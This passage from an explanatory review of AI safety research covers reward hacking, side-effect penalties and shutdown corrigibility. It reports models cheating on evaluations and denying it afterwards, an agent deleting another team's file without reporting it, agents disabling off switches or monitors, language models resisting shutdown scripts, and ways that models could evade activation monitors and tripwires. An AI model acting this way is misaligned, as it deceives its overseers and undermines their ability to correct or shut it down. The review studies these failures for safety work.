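The written principles did about as well as the caps, which weakens the case for the caps. Meek and colleagues expect prompts to work less well under adversarial prompting and over long tasks, where instructions get lost or compressed. That seems plausible, and it is the main argument for working on the activations. The directions also reduced cheating on 309 questions unrelated to code, after the researchers used another 91 to set new thresholds.

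The results are good, but neither group trained a model or designed an attack to get round its cap, so activation capping has not yet had an adaptive evaluation. Meek and colleagues warn that capable models can learn to disguise their activations if they are trained against a monitor that reads them, so they kept their own monitor out of training. They leave tests on deliberately evasive models to future work.

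### Two limits that come with a proof

Clipping does support a guarantee in differential privacy, where the aim is to train a model without revealing much about any one person's data. Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, start from the gradient, the list of changes to the model that a training example calls for. They shrink any gradient g that is longer than a limit C:

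g ← g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C).

If the limit C is 1, a gradient of length 50 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.5 stays the same. The method then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C. Because no example can move the sum by more than C, the noise can be large enough to hide whether any particular example was included.

Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example. For any set S of possible trained models, the method M satisfies

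P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

(This ε is unrelated to the one in PPO.) The clip gives no privacy by itself, but it is needed to work out how much noise to add.

The guarantee lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from about 80% to 73%. The private model used ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. Since e⁸ is almost 3,000, the inequality still allows one person's data to make some outcome thousands of times more likely. In practice, attacks usually reveal much less than this bound allows, but the proof doesn't rule out worse ones. The proof also doesn't protect against programming mistakes. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues used an attack to show that an open-source training program did not satisfy the strong guarantee claimed for it.

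Jessica Taylor (2016) proved a different kind of bound in *Quantilizers*. A maximiser picks the plan with the highest score, however strange it is. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those a trusted human cleaner might follow. It ranks these plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.01 it picks from the best 1%.

The proof is short. A plan in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, because the same total probability now falls on a hundredth of the plans. Every other plan gets a probability of zero. So no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, and for any cost c that is never negative,

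expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under the base distribution.

This is attractive because nobody has to know what c is. If human cleaners cover the camera in one plan out of ten million, the quantilizer does so in at most one out of 100,000, even if covering the camera gets the top score and a maximiser would therefore do it every time.

The bound is useful only if harmful plans are rare in the base distribution, though. If the cleaners cover the camera in one plan out of fifty, the bound on the probability that the system does so is 2, which rules nothing out. The bound also weakens quickly if the system quantilizes each decision separately. For a harm that takes ten particular decisions in a row, the factor could be 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, so it's much better to quantilize whole plans. And a plan from the top 1% of human plans is still one that a human might have come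 up with, so quantilizing sacrifices a lot if the point was to do better than people.

Developers already use a similar method, in which they often have a language model write n answers and keep the one that scores highest. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n, so it is at most n times as likely as when the model writes a single answer. Taking the best of 100 therefore gives the same limit as q = 0.01, a factor of 100.

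These limits can be proven to work because they bound the same quantity that defines the harm. Privacy depends on how much one person's data can affect the outcome, and the clip bounds that effect. A cap on reward, however, bounds a number whose connection to harm is uncertain.

### Planting opportunities to cheat

Amodei and colleagues hoped that a tripwire, which is a weakness planted on purpose, would at least reveal an agent that was willing to cheat. Tripwires don't remove a fault, and the researchers never said they would.

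In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a tripwire for language models that are learning to follow instructions. In this training, a short program often checks the answer. If the instruction is to write a blog title in double angle brackets, like <<title>>, the program may check only for the brackets. A model can then get the reward by copying "<<title>>" without writing an actual title.

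Guo and colleagues wrote a set of trap instructions like this one, each with a list of cheats to check for. The cheats included copied placeholders, dummy list entries, copied section markers and pointless repetition, such as "p p p" to reach a required length. The hack rate is the share of traps where the model's answer matches at least one cheat on the list. The traps were not used in training, so the model was never rewarded for avoiding them.

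With only the simple checking programs, one model's hack rate climbed as high as 65.74% during training. Guo and colleagues then added IntentCheck, in which another language model judges whether the answer does what the user wanted. They report that it cut the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. Without IntentCheck, a model scored 90.0% on a standard test of instruction following, even though the traps showed that its hack rate was high, because the same shortcuts worked on the test. Penalizing drift from the original model did not lower the hack rate much.

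So this tripwire worked as a diagnostic, though it counts only cheats that somebody thought to list. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies the idea to longer command-line tasks, using planted exploits that a program can detect reliably. It also measures whether a prompt can prevent exploits that the prompt doesn't mention.

The objection from 2016 that a capable agent might recognize a tripwire still applies to both designs. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would avoid setting off the tripwire and cheat later. Keeping tripwires out of training removes one way for a model to learn to recognize them, but a capable enough model might do so without having seen them before.

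In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building an AI that wants to set off the tripwire, because its only final goal is to be shut down. Its makers would put a shutdown button in a safe locked with a cryptographic code, and promise the AI access to the button once it has done enough useful work. As long as the AI can't break the code, it does the work to earn access. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, and its makers find out that it had a dangerous ability. The tripwire still works if the AI recognizes it, because the AI has no wish to avoid it.

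An AI that wants to be shut down might try to frighten or annoy people into doing it. Goldstein and Robinson think its makers could adjust the incentives after each failure, for example by responding to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown that leaves the AI too little computing power to cause trouble. They also list failures that the proposal does not really address. An AI that had picked up some other, dangerous goal could behave well in the laboratory to get released, and an AI might change its goals later. Training might also teach an AI to value pressing the shutdown button rather than being shut down, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it.

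All of these depend on whether developers can give an AI one exact goal, which they would also need to do to give it a good goal directly. Shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing, so the proposal makes the task easier. No experiment has tested the proposal yet.

### How often models cheat now

Cheating was still common among models in mid-2026. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports it in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs for each model, including 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.6% for its GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the models did not admit to cheating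 when asked afterwards.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating, but some of what remains takes a different form. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from looking up solutions online to probing the system that ran the test. For four models, a prompt against cheating increased it in some cases.

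The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and averages the share of runs with cheating across the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

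| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. These rates can't be compared with AISI's because the tasks and definitions of cheating differ.

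The tracker can't show what produced the very low rate of 0.8%, because it tests finished models, and each of those combines many fixes with a great deal of other training. The gap between two Gemini 4 models released six days apart does suggest that the rate depends heavily on choices that developers make for each model. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, much as Guo and colleagues kept their traps out of the reward. But the scores are public, and a developer who wants a better one can train on similar scenarios. That might reduce cheating in general or only the kind that Gray Swan measures.

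## Why did each penalty for side effects open a new loophole?

A robot that earns points only for carrying a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. Its designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the room also contains sockets, walls and furniture, and a robot penalised only for listed accidents tends to find the closest strategy that the list doesn't cover. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested penalising side effects in general. Over the next four years researchers proposed several such penalties, most of which fixed a fault in an earlier one.

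### Penalising power

One of the suggestions from 2016 was to penalise an agent for being able to influence its surroundings, whether or not it did so. The usual measure of this ability is empowerment,

E(s) = max I(A; S′),

where A is the agent's future actions, S′ is the future state of the world, and I is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and an agent with a key has more. Subtracting β · E(s) from the reward might stop a cleaning robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never meant to spill any.

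In the same paper, Amodei and colleagues described the flaws of penalizing empowerment. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds at most one bit to an agent's empowerment, because it offers only two options. If somebody writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at its maximum, though the notes harm nobody. The agent can also lower its empowerment by breaking a vase now, because it then can't choose to break it later.

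### Compared with what?

Another approach is to compare the world with a baseline and penalise the difference. The agent's score at each step becomes

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where s′ is the baseline state and d measures how far the real state is from it. Breaking the vase now costs points, because the vase is whole in the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the penalties in this form so that they could test the choice of baseline separately from the choice of d.

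The simplest baseline is the starting state, s₀. But the world also changes by itself, and this baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent those changes. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal just as fast whether or not it interferes. With two of the three distance measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt. With the third, it left the sushi there only because the penalty was already at its maximum whatever the agent did.

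The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the agent may gain by undoing its own good work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and break. Over 20 steps, the agent gets a reward of 1 for taking the vase off the belt and loses 0.1 for each step on which the world differs from the baseline. After collecting the reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

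| What the agent does | Reward | Steps that differ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saves the vase and leaves it alone | 1 | 20 | −1 |
| Saves the vase, then puts it back to break | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |

After the vase has broken in the baseline, an unbroken vase counts as a side effect, and the agent is penalized for it at every step until the end. Even if the penalty is only 0.01 a step, the agent scores 0.80 for leaving the rescued vase alone and 0.95 for breaking it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested a version with a hidden penalty of 2 for breaking the rescued vase, so that saving it was worth 1 and saving it only to break it was worth −1. Agents with the inaction baseline put the vase back.

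The stepwise baseline fixes this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Taking the vase off the belt incurs a penalty of 0.1 once, and from then on the vase is safe in the baseline as well. The agent scores 0.9 if it then leaves the vase alone, and putting it back adds another penalty of 0.1.

But this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate doing nothing from both states and compare the two futures. Turner and colleagues compared them at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that this ignores anything after that moment, so they added up the differences over all future steps.

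Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues noted that an agent whose actions are compared with that crash would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, worried that such an agent might decide that letting go of the wheel was the least disruptive action. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but someone would have to choose a baseline for every task.

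### How far is too far?

The distance measure went through its own repairs. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if the trip takes time. The unreachability measure is

d = 1 − R(s_t; s′_t).

Breaking a vase makes the baseline state unreachable, so the agent receives the maximum penalty of 1. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is also 1, so it doesn't discourage an agent that has broken one vase from breaking more.

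Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state s in the set S of possible states:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

Three vases that can each be whole or broken give eight states. If travel time doesn't count, breaking one vase makes four of the eight states unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2. The penalty rises to 3/4 for breaking two vases and 7/8 for breaking all three. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents using the unreachability measure pushed a box into a corner, where it was stuck for good. Agents using relative reachability took a slightly longer route and left the box where they could still move it.

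The penalty grows with the damage, but slowly. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first adds 1/2 to the penalty, and breaking the other 99 adds slightly less than 1/2 in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to states that people care about, which would require learning from people which states those are.

Relative reachability also penalizes only the loss of reachable states. An agent that disables its off switch can reach more states than one that is about to be shut down, so it receives no penalty for disabling the switch. And the calculation covers every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds.

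### Protecting random goals

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, deals with both problems. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent learns how well it could pursue each one. Its reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

where Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still get on goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are two goals, and after doing nothing the agent could get 10 on one and 20 on the other. If breaking a machine lowers these to 7 and 19, the penalty is λ · 4/30. Turner and colleagues reasoned that an action which makes many goals harder probably also harms the goal that the designer should have specified. Increases cost as much as losses, so the agent pays for disabling its off switch.

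They tested AUP in five small gridworlds, along with versions that each lacked some part of it.

| Agent | What it did wrong |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Wedged a crate in a corner, bumped into a person, disabled its off switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Disabled its off switch, put the vase back |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Disabled its off switch, stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person |
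| AUP, inaction baseline | Put the vase back |
| AUP, counting only losses | Disabled its off switch |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | Disabled its off switch |
| AUP, with simulated futures | Nothing |

The version that looked one step ahead failed because a single step makes little difference. At the discount rate used, the value of staying switched on is 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits a step, so the penalty for disabling it is 1 before scaling. If the comparison were with being shut down, the penalty would be 250. But the only version that passed every test had a perfect model of its world, which real agents don't have.

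### SafeLife

Each of the gridworlds had dozens of states and one possible side effect. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife, a harder game played on a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red cells. It earns no points for sparing the green patterns nearby, which are often fragile. The side-effect score compares the final positions of the green cells with where they would have been without the agent.

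Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In levels with "spawners", which keep producing new cells, these agents tended to destroy the spawners, much as the agent in the other experiment took away the sushi.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue that reward, then trained on the real task with the AUP penalty.

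| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. On two of the tasks without spawners, agents penalised for every change from the start caused even fewer side effects but earned less reward. On tasks with spawners, they usually earned none.

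The reason AUP worked is less clear. In the gridworlds, more auxiliary goals had meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife four or eight goals did worse than one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They also suspected that the penalty helped the agents learn the task. In the main comparison, they tested agents on the same levels used in training. When they made the penalty large enough, the agents stopped moving.

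### Building a helper

Stuart Armstrong raised a more basic objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). He imagined a robot whose goal is to reach a blue button and which is penalized if its ability to reach a red button changes. The robot builds a second robot and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then pursue the blue button by any means. Building this helper leaves the first robot's own route to the red button just as short, so it incurs no penalty. The first robot then does nothing forever, which the stepwise baseline never penalizes, so nothing restrains the helper.

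The inaction baseline is harder to evade, but a robot can still do it by using a helper it doesn't control. If the helper took orders, its abilities would count as the robot's own. An independent helper can walk past the red button without any penalty, as long as it doesn't press it. The obvious repair is to count the helper's abilities too, but Armstrong replied that the helper might be as simple as a rolling boulder, and it makes no sense to ask where a boulder could have decided to go. A robot may not even need a helper. If it disables its own ability to turn, it can walk past the red button without penalty because it can no longer reach the button.

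Armstrong thought this hurt AUP more than relative reachability. A helper lets an agent gain more power than AUP is meant to allow, but it doesn't let the agent avoid relative reachability's penalty for losing abilities. Armstrong worked this out by hand for a toy world, and none of the agents in the experiments above did anything like building a helper. In the comments, one reader compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's child breaks a vase, and expected a robust measure to need a lot of detail about the world. Another thought responsibility was a distraction and said that simple measures already worked in complex environments. But SafeLife doesn't test whether an agent would build a helper.

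### A principle or a pile of corrections?

The work on distance measures did converge. Krakovna and colleagues showed that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) are both weighted sums of changes in what the agent can attain, and that relative reachability is roughly AUP with one auxiliary goal for each state. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five of their tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The measures now differ mostly in how much computation they need and which goals they include.

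Researchers did not converge on one baseline. Each baseline is a guess about which changes the agent is responsible for, and researchers revised the guess whenever a test showed it was wrong. Amodei and colleagues had pointed out at the start that side effects are a proxy for harm to other people's interests, and that nobody needs to prevent a side effect everyone likes. A penalty based only on the agent's own abilities does not account for those interests. This work produced a fairly principled way to measure change, but researchers only patched the account of which changes the agent is responsible for.

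### Language-model agents

Very little of this work has reached language-model agents. The most direct test comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Their system replaces the auxiliary goals with scores q_i from several overseers, which can be smaller language models, and picks the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ · Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

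where U is the main agent's own rating and a₀ is a safe default action. After each step λ rises if the action did harm and falls slightly if it didn't. They proved that the long-run rate of harm then settles at or below a chosen target, provided that the default is harmless, the overseers' scores always separate it from the other actions, and the system can observe the harm it does.

In a text adventure game, violations fell from 21.5% without the penalty to 10.9% with a target of 10%, while the average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. The system also kept close to its targets on coding tasks, but Overman and Bayati warn that it doesn't suit very rare catastrophes. The adventure game had no "do nothing" option, so they used the action with the fewest ethical violations as the default. That works, but it relies on the kind of judgement about harm that side-effect penalties were supposed to make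 unnecessary.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a more specific penalty, for a side effect the researchers had named in advance. Agents did each other favours, some of which harmed an absent team. Penalising that harm cut its rate from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours designed as traps, and cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks an AUP term above the ordinary task and proves bounds on failure that extend to agents which create other agents. The single-round version avoids the baseline problem by assuming that doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it was.

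Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, dropped the penalty and sorted 536 software tools into five classes by how well someone could undo their effects. An agent must ask before using a tool in the three least reversible classes. Their experiments ran into an old problem when restoring a file to its state before the agent's edit also erased changes that another writer had made since. A more careful method used the saved original to reverse only the agent's edit. It kept the other writer's changes when the two edits were in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits unresolved.

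## How have fixes for the shutdown problem fared?

Several agents with side-effect penalties still disabled their off switch, because an agent that is off can't earn reward. Some researchers have tried to design goals that give an agent no reason to resist shutdown. Others have simply told language models to allow shutdown.

In 2015, Soares and colleagues set out what a full solution would have to achieve. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a goal under which it would:

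1. shut down when somebody presses the button;
2. have no incentive to prevent a press;
3. have no incentive to cause a press;
4. build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

They used shutdown, the crudest kind of correction, as a simplified model of correction in general. They didn't expect anybody to attach such a button to a real agent.

### Why a fixed payoff fails

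The simplest design pays the agent a fixed amount c for shutting down after a press and gives it its normal reward otherwise. The agent acts once, sees whether anybody has pressed the button, and then shuts down or carries on. If the first action is worth v when nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is p, the agent expects to score

(1 − p) · v + p · c.

Suppose an agent's ordinary work is worth 10 points and there is a 0.5 chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent could instead give up 1 point to manipulate them, either by talking them out of pressing the button or by provoking them into it.

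| First action | Worth if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Resist shutdown | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Seek shutdown | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

The payoff c is safe only between 7.75 and 10.25. The agent does better than ordinary work by resisting shutdown if c is lower, and by seeking shutdown if c is higher. An agent that seeks shutdown may deliberately cause harm to get somebody to press the button, which is also a worry about AI systems whose goal is to be shut down.

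The safe range of payoffs shrinks as manipulation gets easier. If manipulation lowers the agent's score by k points, the range runs from 10 − 2.25k to 10 + 0.25k. When k is 0.1, that is 9.775 to 10.025, and when k is 0, only a payoff of exactly 10 works. A more capable agent can probably manipulate people more easily, so the designer has the least room for error with the most capable agents.

The designer also has to know in advance that ordinary work will be worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery and can achieve far more by staying on, the old payoff is much too low.

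In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and then it has to switch to electric cars. It can also divert some of its capacity into lobbying to delay or hasten the press. Holtman tried seven rewards for building an electric car after the press, from 0.5 to 3.5. The agent lobbied to delay the press at rewards of 1.5 and below, lobbied to hasten it at 2.5 and above, and didn't lobby at 2.0.

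### Utility indifference

Utility indifference, first proposed by Stuart Armstrong, replaces the fixed payoff with one that adjusts itself. After a press, the agent gets its shutdown reward plus a correction,

f(a) = E[normal reward | no press, a] − E[shutdown reward | press, a],

where a is its first action and E means the expected value. The second term cancels whatever the agent expects from shutting down, and the first replaces it with what the agent would have expected from staying on. In the example, ordinary work is now worth 10 whether or not anybody presses the button, and manipulation is worth 9 either way. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent won't pay any cost, however small, to change the chance of a press.

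However, the correction also compensates the agent for any damage it does to its own shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives the example of an AI that coordinates drones all over the world. If somebody presses the button, the drones should land safely before the AI shuts down. Suppose arranging this in advance reduces the AI's normal reward from 10 points to 9.9. If the AI skips the arrangement, it can expect the drones to fall out of the sky after a press, but the correction then rises by exactly enough to cancel the loss. The AI therefore still expects 10 points and skips the arrangement. For the same reason, it has no incentive to maintain the button or to build other agents that obey the button.

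The formula's "no press" condition causes a stranger failure. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, then "no press" implies heads, so it expects 10. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would shut it down.

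Soares and colleagues thought that a different treatment of "if" might fix the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about fixing the agent's neglect of the button, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent also causes the neglect.

Jessica Taylor's later version, causal indifference, corrects the earlier failure to prepare for shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe an agent that plans as if someone it can't influence decides whether the shutdown button is pressed. It adds up how well a plan would do in each case, so it prepares for both and avoids building agents that won't shut down. But it still has no reason to keep its users informed, and obeying every request doesn't make it much safer if they never learn that they should ask it to shut down.

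Carey and Everitt therefore require three properties. The agent must obey, it must make sure its user knows enough to request shutdown whenever shutdown would be better, and it must always be possible to turn it off without harm, so that it can't make itself indispensable. They proved that an agent with all three properties leaves its user no worse off on average than a neutral baseline. None of the earlier designs they examined guarantees all three without strong assumptions. Their own algorithm does, but two of its constraints refer to what the user truly values, and they point out that a designer who could specify those values could simply build an agent to pursue them.

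### What the later designs assume

Other designs rely on different assumptions, and most of them give something up.

| Design | What it relies on | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | A correct model of how the person's wishes could vary | An agent with a faulty model may ignore the request |
| Safe interruptibility | A learner that can't modify itself | Nothing makes the agent keep its switch |
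| No preference between run lengths | Training that removes the preference | The agent may pass up large gains from a longer run |
| Ranked objectives | A reliable measure of each objective | The agent waits for approval before it acts |
| Corrigibility transformation | Accurate predictions of what would follow a refusal | Interfering with the request channel must cost something |

In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, a robot aims to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2, but letting the person switch it off when the plan is bad raises that to 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, even without a special rule about shutdown.

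*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that this argument can fail if the programmers make a mistake. In the example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe one is worth 1. In a tenth of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates 54 where the true value is −50. It then takes the risky action whatever anybody tells it, because by its calculation the action is always worth at least 2. The person therefore loses 50 points in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. They can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so no way of giving instructions makes the robot worth using.

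Carey then tried some patches. Forcing the robot to obey a shutdown command made it worth using again, until Carey gave it a detour around the place where the command worked. A large reward for shutting down made the robot shut down even when it had no fault. A simple form of utility indifference worked if the detour slightly reduced the robot's reward, but failed if the detour slightly increased it.

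None of this contradicts the proof for the off-switch game, which assumes that the robot's model is correct. But people need an off switch mostly for cases where something in the design is wrong. Carey recommended a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it. The module itself is close to a patch, and it is attractive because it depends on little else being right.

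Laurent Orseau and Armstrong developed safe interruptibility, which concerns what an agent learns from being interrupted. Suppose a corridor leads to a reward of 10, but half the time somebody stops the robot there and it gets nothing. The Sarsa method learns from what the robot actually did next, so it may value the corridor at about 5 and prefer a detour worth 8. Q-learning values the corridor by the best action available there, so the interruptions don't lower that value. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a small change to Sarsa gives it much the same property. The result holds only for agents that can't modify themselves, so it doesn't cover an agent that could delete its own shutdown code.

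The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from a theorem about preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the theorem's conditions, one of which is that the agent doesn't care for its own sake whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. Under these conditions, an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events (trajectories) of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well in whatever time it has, but has no reason to give anything up for more time.

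To produce such agents, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues rewarded them for varying the length of their runs at random and for collecting as many coins as possible in each run. In small gridworlds, the agents did nearly as well as possible on both counts. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) objects that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed, so it may still behave badly.

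Nayebi proved in 2025 that no single reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent receives zero reward after shutting down, can tamper with its reward to get more than twice the highest genuine one, and receives a positive reward for some catastrophes. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, since a reward that is positive for catastrophes is already badly wrong.

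Nayebi's alternative uses five separate objectives in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. Nayebi weights them so that success at the task can never make up for acting without approval. In the single-step version, the best policy always waits for approval, which would be very slow for an agent that takes thousands of actions.

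The theorem for many steps also has a demanding condition, which limits it to agents that care very little about the future. Let γ be how much the agent values a reward one step from now compared with the same reward now, and let α be the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. The theorem requires one of the safety margins, which is at most α, to exceed a quantity larger than 8α · γ / (1 − γ). This is possible only if γ is below 1/9. For those agents, the bound on the chance of failure includes a factor that exceeds 387 million by the tenth step, so the bound is useful only if the agent's errors are minute.

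Hudson's corrigibility transformation tries to avoid any loss of performance. Suppose going straight to a target is worth 10 to an agent if it refuses shutdown requests and 5 if it accepts them, while making a detour to block the requests is worth 9. The transformation first lets the agent refuse without penalty, so the agent gains nothing from the detour. It then scores every action as if the agent were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

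| Action | Original score | Score with a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Block requests first, accept any that arrive | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent gets this score as soon as it chooses, and later rewards don't count, so it gains nothing by staying on. Hudson proved that this agent does as well as the original until somebody sends a request. The proof requires, among other things, that the original goal places no value on its own survival. The scores also have to be right, and in practice a neural network would have to predict them. An extension covers new agents that the agent builds, but it assumes a known list of the actions that create disobedient ones.

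Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. Hudson gave the models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1.0% of the time, though they still cheated in 92.2% of runs. However, Hudson didn't compare the transformed goal with a plain instruction to leave the monitor alone, which might have worked just as well.

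### "Allow shutdown"

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested a plain instruction of this kind. As Thorstad reports, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut the model down. They counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

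An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task lowered its rate to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered the rate to 2%.

The wording may have had such an effect because the models had been told to finish the problems and had no clear reason to think that shutdown took priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind followed up by testing three leading models, starting from the stronger shutdown instruction. They eliminated the remaining resistance by explaining that complying meant continuing to ask for the next task. Telling the models that a more capable system was about to replace them also eliminated it. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more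 after hearing that, so confusion about the instructions seems the better explanation. If so, the clearer instruction fixed the cause of the resistance, even though it looks like a patch.

The instruction works because the models mostly behave as if they want to do what they are told. It would protect much less against a model that had acquired its own goal and followed instructions only while doing so served that goal.

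### Is the formal work worth its cost?

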